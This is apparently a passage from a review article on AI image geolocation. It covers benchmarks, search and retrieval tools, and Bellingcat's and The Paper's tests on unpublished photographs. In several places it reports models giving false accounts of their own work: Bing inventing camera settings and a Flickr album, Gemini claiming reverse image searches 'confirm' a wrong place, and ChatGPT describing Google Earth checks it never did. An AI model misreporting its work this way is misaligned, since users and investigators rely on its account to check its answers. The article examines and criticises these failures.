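All five models did better when they chose their own moves than when they moved at random. But GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Scout had lower mean errors with fixed views, so letting a model explore is not always better than showing it more of the street. A sixth model, Geo-R1, issued invalid commands in 87% of its turns and hardly explored.

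Gemini's median error fell from 84 km with eight views to 5 km with its own moves. This drop overstates the improvement, because the share of rounds in which Gemini named the right city rose only from 41.5% to 50.1%. Once about half the answers are in the right city, the median error falls to roughly the size of a city.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that exploration refines a good first guess but seldom corrects a bad one. The median first guess was 847 km off in rounds that ended in the right city and 2,341 km off in rounds that failed, partly because some locations are easier than others. But even a guess 847 km off is in the wrong city, so models corrected a large error in at least half of the successful rounds. The conclusion fits the failed rounds better, where most models hardly improved with further moves and Gemini got worse after the fifth. Removing the limit on actions did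 not help. Gemini's city accuracy averaged 39.5% without the limit, although it varied widely between runs.

*ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) let models turn, tilt and zoom within 2,207 panoramas. The models could infer the general kind of place, but they still struggled to give an exact position and to stay spatially consistent from one view to the next.

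## When web search helps and when it misleads: EarthWhere and HybridGeo

Ji and colleagues gave a model map tools. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tested what web search adds. They built a benchmark called EarthWhere and ran six commercial models on it with and without search. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may search better.

### A country task and a street task

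The country task has 500 panoramas. For each one, the model chooses among four countries. The wrong options are usually neighbours of the right one, such as Argentina, Bolivia and Peru for a road in Chile. Qian and colleagues used another model to discard scenes with flags, distinctive shop lettering or number plates. The remaining scenes show things like trees, fences and road surfaces, which are hard to turn into a search query.

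The street task has 310 pictures taken from videos in which people work out a location step by step and then reveal it. Of these, 188 come from the Chinese site Bilibili and 122 from YouTube. The pictures contain more detail, and some come with a hint, such as the country. Some questions require coordinates, and others require a place name. Place names are scored by the share of administrative levels the model gets right before its first mistake. If the hint is "China" and the model names the right province and city but the wrong county, town and street, it scores 2 out of 5, or 40%.

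The street task also measures whether the model's explanation uses the right cues. Volunteers checked 861 cues from the videos, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which of them each explanation had used to narrow down the location. Because some cues are more useful than others, each receives a weight called a Shapley value:

*w*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with cue *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

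*K* is the number of cues, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out cue *i*. The judge estimates *v*(*S*), the quality of answer that someone could reach from the cues in *S* alone. The weight is what cue *i* adds on average across every possible order of the cues. For the barber's shop in Springfield, suppose the name alone is worth 0.3, the telephone number alone 0.7, and both together 1. The weights are then 0.3 and 0.7, so an explanation that uses only the name scores 0.3, even though it uses half the cues.

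This score measures the model's written explanation, which may not be what produced its answer. The score correlated only weakly with answer quality, between 0.12 and 0.39 depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own explanations.

### Results with and without search

Each cell gives the score without search, then the score with it. Qian and colleagues published the country scores only as a chart, so the country column is calculated from their street results and the overall scores in the project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Where on Earth?*. The other two columns cover the questions that ask for a named place.

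| Model | Right country | Named place, Bilibili | Named place, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% → 64% | 26.1% → 26.8% | 79.6% → 84.7% |
| o3 | 65% → 64% | 23.9% → 22.0% | 79.7% → 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62% → 48% | 23.2% → 19.2% | 71.9% → 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61% → 61% | 23.6% → 28.1% | 78.9% → 75.6% |
| o4-mini | 46% → 51% | 16.5% → 20.8% | 61.2% → 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% → 42% | 15.3% → 20.1% | 61.6% → 72.4% |

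Gemini 2.5 Pro without search had the highest country accuracy, 68.4%. The best open model, GLM-4.5V, reached 43.8%. Qian and colleagues report that search lowered country accuracy by an average of 1.72 points, but GPT-4o's drop of 13.2 points accounts for all of it. The other five models hardly changed on average, and with 500 questions, their individual changes could be due to chance.

Search helped more on the street task. The average score rose from 21.4% to 22.8% on Bilibili pictures and from 72.2% to 76.9% on YouTube ones. Qian and colleagues describe both as relative gains of 6.5%, but the absolute gains were 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The YouTube scores are based on only 26 pictures, so o3's rise of 10 points means fewer than three more correct answers.

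The questions that ask for coordinates give a larger YouTube sample of up to 96 pictures, and they show a more mixed effect:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% → 65.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| o3 | 54.7% → 55.2% | 84.2% → 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% → 47.4% | 82.1% → 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% → 63.5% | 81.1% → 81.3% |
| o4-mini | 27.1% → 52.7% | 68.8% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% → 57.3% | 86.5% → 81.3% |

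All six models placed more pictures within 1 km of the true location when they could search, but four of them placed fewer within 200 km. With search, o4-mini nearly doubled its accuracy within 1 km but found the right region about as often as without it. In SpotAgent and Thinking with Map, too, tools mostly turned a roughly correct guess into a precise one.

On the equivalent Bilibili questions, no model placed more than 3 of 47 pictures within 1 km, with or without search. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sites to regional bias, since the YouTube pictures are mostly from Europe and America and the Bilibili ones mostly from China. The Bilibili puzzles may also be harder.

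Search did not generally lead the models to use more of the cues. The cue score fell in 18 of 24 comparisons. On the YouTube coordinate questions, GPT-5's cue score dropped from 0.52 to 0.35, while its accuracy within 1 km rose by 13 points. Only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning is available, which may explain the low score. GPT-5 may also have found some answers without using the cues, because every picture comes from a public video that reveals the location.

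### Why search had little to work with

Web search needs something specific to look up. Jia and colleagues reported their large gain on photographs that nearly all show part of a business name, whereas such names are deliberately left out of the country task.

GPT-4o correctly located a dusty road in Chile without search but got the country wrong with it. Without search, it noted that the trees and fences suggested Chilean farmland. With search, it described a flat, dry landscape found in both Chile and Argentina, and chose Argentina because such landscapes are common there. The second answer mentions no web page, so a misleading search result can't explain the error. Enabling search seems to have changed how the model answered, and it overlooked the trees and fences.

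A model can also search only for places that fit its first guess. One 1950s photograph shows a crowded beach near Littlehampton, on the south coast of England. The hint allowed for northern Europe or the south of the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the sea wall as Belgian or Dutch in style and listed queries such as "Ostend beach 1950s" and "Scheveningen pier 1950s". None of the listed queries named an English resort. The model reported that old photographs of Ostend showed the same sand, deckchairs and railing, and answered Ostend, about 246 km from the correct location.

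Qian and colleagues call this an incomplete search, but more searches of the same kind would have found more Belgian beaches. A search for English resorts could have shown that they looked just as similar to the photograph. The answer also includes the claim that reverse image searches "confirm" the location, which cannot be true because the photograph was taken in England.

Vague queries cause a related problem. In *LocationAgent*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 300 photographs from China that people had located, and instructed it to base every answer on retrieved evidence and not to guess.

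| Search tools | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.00% | 47.67% | 58.00% |
| Text search | 21.33% | 43.67% | 49.67% |
| Image search | 36.33% | 76.17% | 75.33% |
| Both | 54.33% | 82.00% | 84.67% |

Text search alone made the agent ten times as likely to give a location within 1 km of the correct one, but less likely to name the right city. Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in city accuracy to queries such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers". Many Chinese cities fit that description, so the results did not narrow down the location, and the ban on guessing kept the model from relying on its training instead. Image search did better because it compares the picture directly, which loses less detail than describing it in words.

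### Longer reasoning with few cues

Qian and colleagues also varied how much reasoning three OpenAI models did before answering. On the country task, moving from medium to high effort raised o3's accuracy by 1.3 points but did not improve o4-mini's. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.51 points without search and 1.47 points with it. These changes are small and do not suggest that extra reasoning makes up for missing cues.

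On the street task, EarthWhere reports that raising reasoning effort from low to medium helped, but raising it to high added nothing more. With search on, the average score for named places rose between low and medium effort from 21.4% to 24.4% on Bilibili pictures and from 74.2% to 78.6% on YouTube pictures. The YouTube gain may be an error, because it depends on a score of 83.1% for GPT-5 at medium effort, which the paper's complete results list as the score without search. The score listed with search is 69.9%, which would make the average 74.2%, the same as at low effort.

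In one example of what Qian and colleagues call overthinking, GLM-4.5V received an aerial view of Dalian, in north-eastern China. It considered Xiamen, Qingdao and Dalian, rejected Dalian because its "coastline is different", and chose Xiamen, about 1,600 km away. More reasoning led it to consider the right city, but without a map to compare with the picture, it had no new evidence for choosing among the three.

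Adding one to three of the verified cues to the prompt worked better. Scores generally rose, though GPT-4o's fell. This suggests that some of the errors occurred because the models had missed cues.

### When similar photographs poison the context

A system can retrieve photographs instead of web pages. Software converts a picture into a list of numbers, finds the pictures in a geotagged collection whose numbers are most similar, and gives the model their locations. But similar pictures can come from distant places. *G3*, a retrieval system from 2024, was designed partly because earlier methods confused such places.

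Tang, Gong and Li (2026, *ISPRS International Journal of Geo-Information*) report that putting the retrieved candidates directly into the prompt causes severe "context poisoning", in which the candidates draw the model towards the wrong answer.

For example, suppose a model is shown a photograph of a fjord in New Zealand and, judging by the plants, favours New Zealand over Norway by 3 to 1. The software then adds five similar pictures to the prompt, all from Norway, each of which alone would favour Norway by 2 to 1. If the model treats them as independent evidence, together they favour Norway by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the final odds are about 11 to 1 for Norway. But all five are there for the same reason, that Norwegian fjords look similar and people photograph them often. If the model counts them as one piece of evidence, New Zealand still leads by 3 to 2.

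The prompt may also contain only the candidates' coordinates and place names. The model then can't see that the plants in the Norwegian pictures are different, and five matching locations look like agreement.

Tang and colleagues' system, HybridGeo, keeps the two sources apart until the end:

1. The retrieval stream compares the photograph with known locations and groups the matches into likely regions.
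2. The reasoning stream gives the photograph to a vision-language model without any candidates, and the model produces its own coordinates.
3. A final module compares the two results. If they are close, it takes a weighted average. If they conflict, it chooses one according to confidence.

Choosing one result makes sense when they conflict, because their average can be wrong even if one of them is right. For example, the midpoint between Springfield, Illinois, and Springfield, Massachusetts, is near Akron, Ohio.

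Agreement between the streams is more informative than agreement between a model and candidates it has already seen, because neither stream's answer can be copied from the other. But the streams can still share a bias. Photo collections and training text both cover famous places more heavily, so both streams might return the same famous place instead of a lesser-known one with the same name. When the streams conflict, the result depends on how well confidence reflects accuracy, and *GeoContext* found that models were often highly confident when they accepted a false location.

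HybridGeo placed 73.89% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 750 km. Tang and colleagues report that it beat the retrieval baseline by 7.27% and 8.23%, and that it also beat a model working alone and one with candidates in its prompt. These results support their claim about poisoning, but 73.89% is not unusually high for this test. In the comparison Li, Jia and colleagues published with *REVERSE*, Geo-R scored 75.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B, with no tools or special training, scored 72.8%. The 750 km threshold is also too coarse to show whether the method helps find a particular street or shop.

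Candidates in a prompt are not always harmful. *GeoMetric* (2026) gives its model a ranked list of them, with instructions to compare the architecture, plants, road signs and language. It describes the result as a mixture:

P(location | photograph) = Σ P(candidate | photograph) × P(location | photograph, candidate)

The first term is the weight the retrieval software gives a candidate, and the second is where the model would place the photograph given that candidate. The list helps when retrieval usually ranks the right region first, but the formula leads to the wrong answer when retrieval gives a wrong region a high weight. The *GeoMetric* prompt describes the first candidate as the most reliable, which would make a bad first match more damaging.

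### Training a model to search: GeoVista

In *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that decides when to search. One of its two tools enlarges part of the picture, and the other returns up to ten web results. Like SpotAgent, it is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Training began with about 2,000 worked examples, in which a larger model chose parts of the picture to enlarge and wrote search queries. Wang and colleagues kept the examples with wrong answers to teach the habit of investigating. The second stage, reinforcement learning, used 12,000 pictures. An answer earned 4 points for the right city, 2 for only the right province or state, 1 for only the right country, and 0 otherwise.

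This reward, like SpotAgent's, favours guessing. In the barber's shop example, naming the wrong Springfield earns 1 point for the right country, the same as answering only "United States", and declining to answer earns 0.

The test was GeoBench, the set later used for Thinking with Map. Wang and colleagues excluded famous landmarks and pictures with no useful cues.

| Model | Right city | Within 3 km | Median error |
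|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 32.57% | 29.30% | 2,210 km |
| GeoVista | 72.68% | 52.83% | 2.35 km |
| GPT-5 | 67.11% | 55.12% | 1.86 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.29% | 58.11% | 1.67 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.98% | 64.45% | 0.80 km |

A small open model thus came close to much larger commercial ones. Wang and colleagues credit its learned reasoning and its tools, "especially the web-search tool", but they didn't test the finished model without search. Removing reinforcement learning from the training reduced city accuracy on ordinary photographs from 72.27% to 57.23%, and removing the worked examples reduced it to 43.63%. The model could have learned both geography and search skills from the 12,000 pictures, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

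The experiments show that access to tools is not enough to locate pictures reliably. The base model had the same two tools and still named the right city for less than a third of the pictures. Three other open models with these tools, all trained to investigate images but not to work out where they were taken, did worse than the base model.

Li, Jia and colleagues found something similar with an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B. Adding tools raised its accuracy within 25 km from 32.3% to 36.0% but lowered it within 750 km from 62.6% to 60.9%. The short-range gain may not come from better evidence, because the share of runs that ended in usable coordinates also rose, from 71.3% to 83.0%. Among those runs, accuracy within 25 km fell from about 45% to 43%.

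### When a search can correct a wrong guess

If a model wrongly guesses that the barber's shop is in Illinois, a web search can correct the mistake only if the model has read the telephone number correctly. The model must also judge correctly whether a cue is evidence of the location. Grok failed to do this when it searched for Venice because of a shirt.

The query must also allow for results that contradict the guess. Searching for "Barber Springfield Illinois" will return Illinois barbers wherever the photograph was taken, just as Gemini's searches returned Belgian beaches. Searching for the telephone number alone could lead to any of the four towns.

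The source also has to cover the place. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models*, GeoVista's results come from sites such as Tripadvisor, Instagram and Wikipedia, which probably cover tourist districts better than ordinary streets. *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of general questions about pictures, reports that finding relevant material from Chinese social media and specialist communities is a major obstacle. Only 0.12% of 1,623 web searches produced useful evidence, compared with 5.69% of 334 page visits.

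Finally, the model has to abandon Illinois when the telephone number leads to Massachusetts. *NoteVQA* names this as the other main obstacle. Of its 252 questions, the model answered 28 correctly without search and incorrectly with it. It ran about as many searches on those questions (7.1 on average) as on the ones where search helped (6.9), so the number of searches does not explain the difference.

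A weakness at any of these steps limits the whole process. If each of the four succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a search would correct about 41% of wrong guesses. A perfect search engine, with the other three steps unchanged, would raise that only to 51%.

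## Unpublished photographs: Bellingcat's tests

In EarthWhere's street task, a model with search could find the source video instead of working out the answer. An unpublished photograph prevents this because reverse image search has no copy to find. The model also can't have learned the photograph's caption or geotag in training.

Even if a photograph is unpublished, the model may have been trained on others of the same place. A new picture of the Eiffel Tower, for example, resembles thousands of existing ones. Even in live GeoGuessr matches, Haas and colleagues found that 1.8% of locations were within 100 metres of one in their system's training data. An unpublished photograph therefore tests whether a model can locate a place without having been trained on that particular picture, which is closer to what an investigator needs. Testers also have to remove the coordinates that phones often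 store in the image file.

Journalists can't reuse a test photograph once they publish it to illustrate their results, but readers can't rerun the test if the photographs stay secret.

### From Bing to a beach in Noordwijk

Bellingcat first tested chatbots on its own photographs in 2023. *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* describes giving Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard pictures of Canadian streets, with the city and date, and asking for exact coordinates. Bing placed Edmonton's city hall at the High Level Bridge, although the picture shows no bridge. It named the right building only after the tester described the pyramid-shaped roof. For another Edmonton picture, Bard mentioned an "Edmonton Space and Science Centre", which doesn't exist, and linked to a space centre in Vancouver.

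For a photograph of a street corner in Ottawa, Bing listed a camera model and exposure settings that were not in the file, linked to a Flickr album that did not exist, and described a sign for Parliament Hill that was not in the picture. Its coordinates were only about 200 metres off, but Bing had been told the city and could have placed a point in central Ottawa without any evidence from the photograph. The tester could spot the inventions because he had taken the picture himself.

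People make conversion errors too. The article gives the longitude of Edmonton's city hall as 113.49 without a minus sign, which would put the building in eastern Siberia.

In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs and compared the results with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. Lens could not find copies of these unpublished photographs, so it must have relied on other pictures of the same or similar places.

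Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* followed in August 2025. It left out five photographs that had appeared in the June article and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best, replacing OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had won in June. The newer GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. For a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high named the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country.

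One photograph shows a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the June round, most models correctly placed it on the Dutch coast, but many answered Scheveningen, a seaside resort that also has a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so the dunes should have ruled it out. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the photograph on a beach in France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

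Scheveningen is about 17 km from Noordwijk, so it would count as correct in a test that accepts any answer within 25 km, even though a fact-checker who published it would have named the wrong town.

### Fifty-two new photographs

Postma and Ramalho (2026) ran the third round, reported in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, in response to Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching superhuman ability. They gave each model 52 photographs that had never been online. They chose harder pictures than before and asked for a single set of coordinates for each, so a model could not list several towns or name only a country.

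They tested Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi models. They also included GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the image-matching system GeoCLIP.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, and the leading models placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho call this a marked improvement and write that under specific conditions the best models narrowed down a location faster than a person could.

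Ten out of 52 is 19%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored 18% and 23% in Anthropic's test, which used Flickr pictures that may have been in their training data. The comparison is rough because the two sets of photographs differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the models' accuracy falls sharply on pictures that can't have been in their training data.

With only 52 photographs, each worth nearly 2 percentage points, the sample is too small to separate models with similar scores. If the photographs were a random sample of all such pictures, a score of 10 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 32%, and a score of 27 with a true rate of about 39% to 65%.

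Few models declined to answer. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photographs as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral-large-4 refused one because it contained too little information. Kimi-k2.6 gave no coordinates for one picture, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another. Only the five refusals could reflect a judgement about what the photographs showed, and even those may have been mistaken if another model could locate the same pictures from their contents.

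### Scoring the last few kilometres

Postma and Ramalho used two scores. The first is GeoGuessr's, from the formula that Haas and colleagues worked out:

score = 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492.7)

Here *d* is the distance error in kilometres. An error of 500 metres scores 4,998 and an error of 5 km scores 4,983, so an answer in the right street and one on the other side of town differ by 15 points out of 5,000. Mao and colleagues calculate that the score halves with about every 1,034 km of error.

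The second, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the error. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. The last column below uses an invented scale with this property: 100 × (4 − log₁₀ *d*)/6, where *d* is the error in kilometres. It gives 100 for an error of 10 metres and 0 for 10,000 km.

| Distance error | GeoGuessr score | Example of a logarithmic score |
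|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 38 |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 22 |
| 5,000 km | 175 | 5 |

The difference matters because an investigator has to search the remaining area. A 500-metre radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, which they can search street by street in satellite imagery. A 5 km radius covers about 79 square kilometres, a hundred times as much. GeoGuessr scores the two answers almost equally, although one might take an hour to check and the other several days.

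A logarithmic score also has a weakness, since it can favour a model that makes large errors. Suppose one model is always 20 km off, while another is 100 metres off on three photographs out of five and 3,000 km off on the other two. The first model scores higher on GeoGuessr's formula, with an average of 4,933 points to 3,268, but the second scores higher on the logarithmic scale above, by 53 to 45. An investigator who checks every answer would probably prefer the second model, because three of its five answers lead almost straight to the spot. But anyone who published its answers without checking would get two locations wrong by 3,000 km.

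### Why Bellingcat keeps a human check

Bellingcat is developing its own instructions and tools for general-purpose AI agents. Postma and Ramalho call the preliminary results promising and say these instructions and tools further improved performance.

They still consider people necessary because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. Anthropic's post was about military targeting, where a wrong location can kill people. Bellingcat's reputation also depends on getting precise facts right.

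Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had made a similar point in April 2025, in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes. Higgins compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The work goes faster, but "either way you've got to check if your peaks are stiff".

### How an investigator confirms a location

Bellingcat's *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence* teaches investigators to form hypotheses and test them instead of trusting intuition. The steps below illustrate this with the Noordwijk photograph, but they are a general outline and not Bellingcat's record of the case.

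1. **List the candidates.** The investigator looks for every seaside town that could have a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel, including the less famous ones.
2. **Choose features that differ.** Sand, sea and dunes are common along the Dutch coast. The position of the wheel and the shape of the hotel are more distinctive.
3. **Compare each candidate with satellite and street imagery.** Scheveningen drops out because its wheel is on a pier.
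4. **Find the camera position.** If one edge of the hotel lines up with the centre of the wheel in the photograph, the camera was somewhere on the line that runs through both. A second pair of objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two cross.
5. **Look for contradictions.** From that position, the investigator checks whether anything that should be in view is missing from the photograph.

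The number of matching features needed to identify a place depends on the number of candidates. Suppose 500 places are possible, and each feature would match a wrong place one time in ten. After one match, about 50 wrong places remain. After two, about 5 remain, and after four, the expected number is 0.05. This calculation assumes that the features are independent. A beach, dunes and a promenade tend to occur together, so matching all three may rule out little more than matching one.

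The fourth step also produces precise coordinates for the camera, but a geocoder given the hotel's name returns a point for the hotel. The two points may be hundreds of metres apart.

Reference imagery can be wrong. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps showed as forest. Someone had covered the site with copied squares of trees, and the repeated pattern revealed the edit. Images from other providers showed buildings and paved areas there. An investigator who checked a photograph of those buildings only against Yandex would have rejected the correct location. Unedited imagery can have the same effect, for example if it predates a building or shows a beach in winter, when a seasonal Ferris wheel is in storage.

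Full Fact traced the history of the Glasgow fire clip and matched details of the scene. These were separate lines of evidence, so an error in one would not have affected the other.

### Ten phone photographs from The Paper

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports a similar test from November 2026. The outlet's fact-checkers took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and removed the stored coordinates. They then gave the photographs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, to DeepSeek with search switched on, and to two specialised systems, GeoSeer and the open-source tool Geo-Sleuth.

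ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km. Each placed six photographs within 1 km and seven within 25 km. GeoSeer and Doubao were less precise on most photographs but came first and second on total GeoGuessr points, because they avoided the large misses on which ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth lost points in the remaining three. Bellingcat used two scores because precision and consistency produced different rankings.

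With ten photographs, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest errors, so it can depend heavily on a single picture. Gemini and DeepSeek each placed five photographs within 25 km, but their medians were 259 and 420 km, so their sixth-smallest errors must have been roughly 500 and 830 km. If each had placed one more photograph within 25 km, both medians would have fallen to 25 km or less. The Paper compares these medians with those of GeoGuessr players, but with so few pictures the comparison means very little. The fact-checkers ran each system only once and say the results may be partly random.

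Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photographs by expected difficulty. They expected the easiest to be a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building. It came only seventh on the systems' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The systems did best on a picture from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked fifth. All six answers were within 1 km, and together they earned 29,997.12 out of 30,000 points, which corresponds to an average error of about 140 metres under GeoGuessr's formula.

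Users therefore can't assume that a model will correctly locate a photograph that looks easy. Someone who checked only the difficult pictures would have missed Gemini's wrong answer of Japan.

Some of the checks the models described were weak. For a seaside photograph from Chile, ChatGPT found a 2023 government decree mentioning a dock, promenade and boathouse at Bahía Porvenir, and treated this as evidence that the bay had matching infrastructure. Other Chilean harbours also have docks and promenades. Gemini relied on the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist winds cross mountains, so they suggest a kind of landscape but not a particular bay.

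When a picture contained a shop name, DeepSeek searched for the name and confirmed its answer with the map link on the shop's page. The link shows that shop's address, but not whether another shop has the same name. Doubao's method was better for this problem because it compared the sign and the surrounding street with the photograph. The fact-checkers warn that when the first candidate is wrong, further searching can easily keep adding material in its favour.

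Models also described using map tools they may not have had. After the test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not actually matched the terrain in Google Earth.

Geo-Sleuth's design comes closest to the human procedure. It extracts text, runs a reverse image search and lists candidate places, which a program then ranks. One branch compares shadows, terrain, the skyline and the camera's orientation with map data. Another compares the photograph with satellite images and with street imagery from Google and Baidu. The language model examines only the leading candidates, and the final report includes a margin of error and a confidence rating along with the coordinates.

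Geo-Sleuth was no more accurate than ChatGPT despite its structure, though ten photographs are too few to show which is better. The Paper's fact-checkers suggest that Geo-Sleuth struggles with natural landscapes, where many places look alike. Its report may still be more useful, since an investigator can inspect the candidate locations and the matching images.

### A closed-world benchmark

Academic researchers have also used private photographs. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (2026), Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on pictures that they or people they knew had taken, mostly in Europe. "Closed-world" in the title means that the pictures were never published.

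They asked for a place name instead of coordinates and compared four prompts. The simplest asked only for the answer. Another added "Let's think step by step" but still allowed only the answer in the output. The other two asked for written reasoning, either as a sequence of steps or as alternating observations and deductions. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. With the simplest prompt, it named the exact position for 66% of the photographs, came within 50 km for 78% and got the country right for 93%.

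The 66% cannot be compared with accuracy within 1 km, because an exact position could be either a city or a precise place. A correct answer that names only a large city might leave an investigator hundreds of square kilometres to search.

Di Gisi and colleagues report a set of 100 photographs, but their percentages suggest a smaller set. Of the 108 percentages in their results, 105 match a whole number of photographs out of 41 after normal rounding, and the other three match if rounded down. They mention removing many photographs for privacy reasons, which might explain the difference. If the total was 41, each photograph accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

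That weakens their main conclusion, that written reasoning introduces errors which silent reasoning avoids. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 27% to 32%, a gain of two photographs out of 41, when the prompt asked it to think step by step but output only the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about five, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained none.

Gemini 2.5 Pro cited visual evidence for two wrong locations when given a photograph of Marzamemi, a fishing village in Sicily. When asked to reason in steps, it cited a flat-roofed building with arches, palm trees, warm evening light and common European vans, and chose Tyre, in Lebanon, about 1,900 km away. When asked to alternate observations and deductions, it identified a red building on a small island as a Greek chapel and named a beach in Crete, about 940 km away. Palms, arches and small harbours are found around much of the Mediterranean,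 and neither answer gave a reason to rule out Sicily.

Running the model twice would at least have revealed the disagreement here.

The alternating prompt is based on ReAct, the pattern SpotAgent uses, but here an "Action" is only a written deduction, and the study describes no search or map tools. Yet Di Gisi and colleagues write that the model cross-checked its clues with maps and Street View in a Copenhagen example and verified them against external resources in a Milan example. The model could not have done these checks without such tools. The accuracy figures count both answers as successes because it named the right street in Copenhagen and the right park in Milan.
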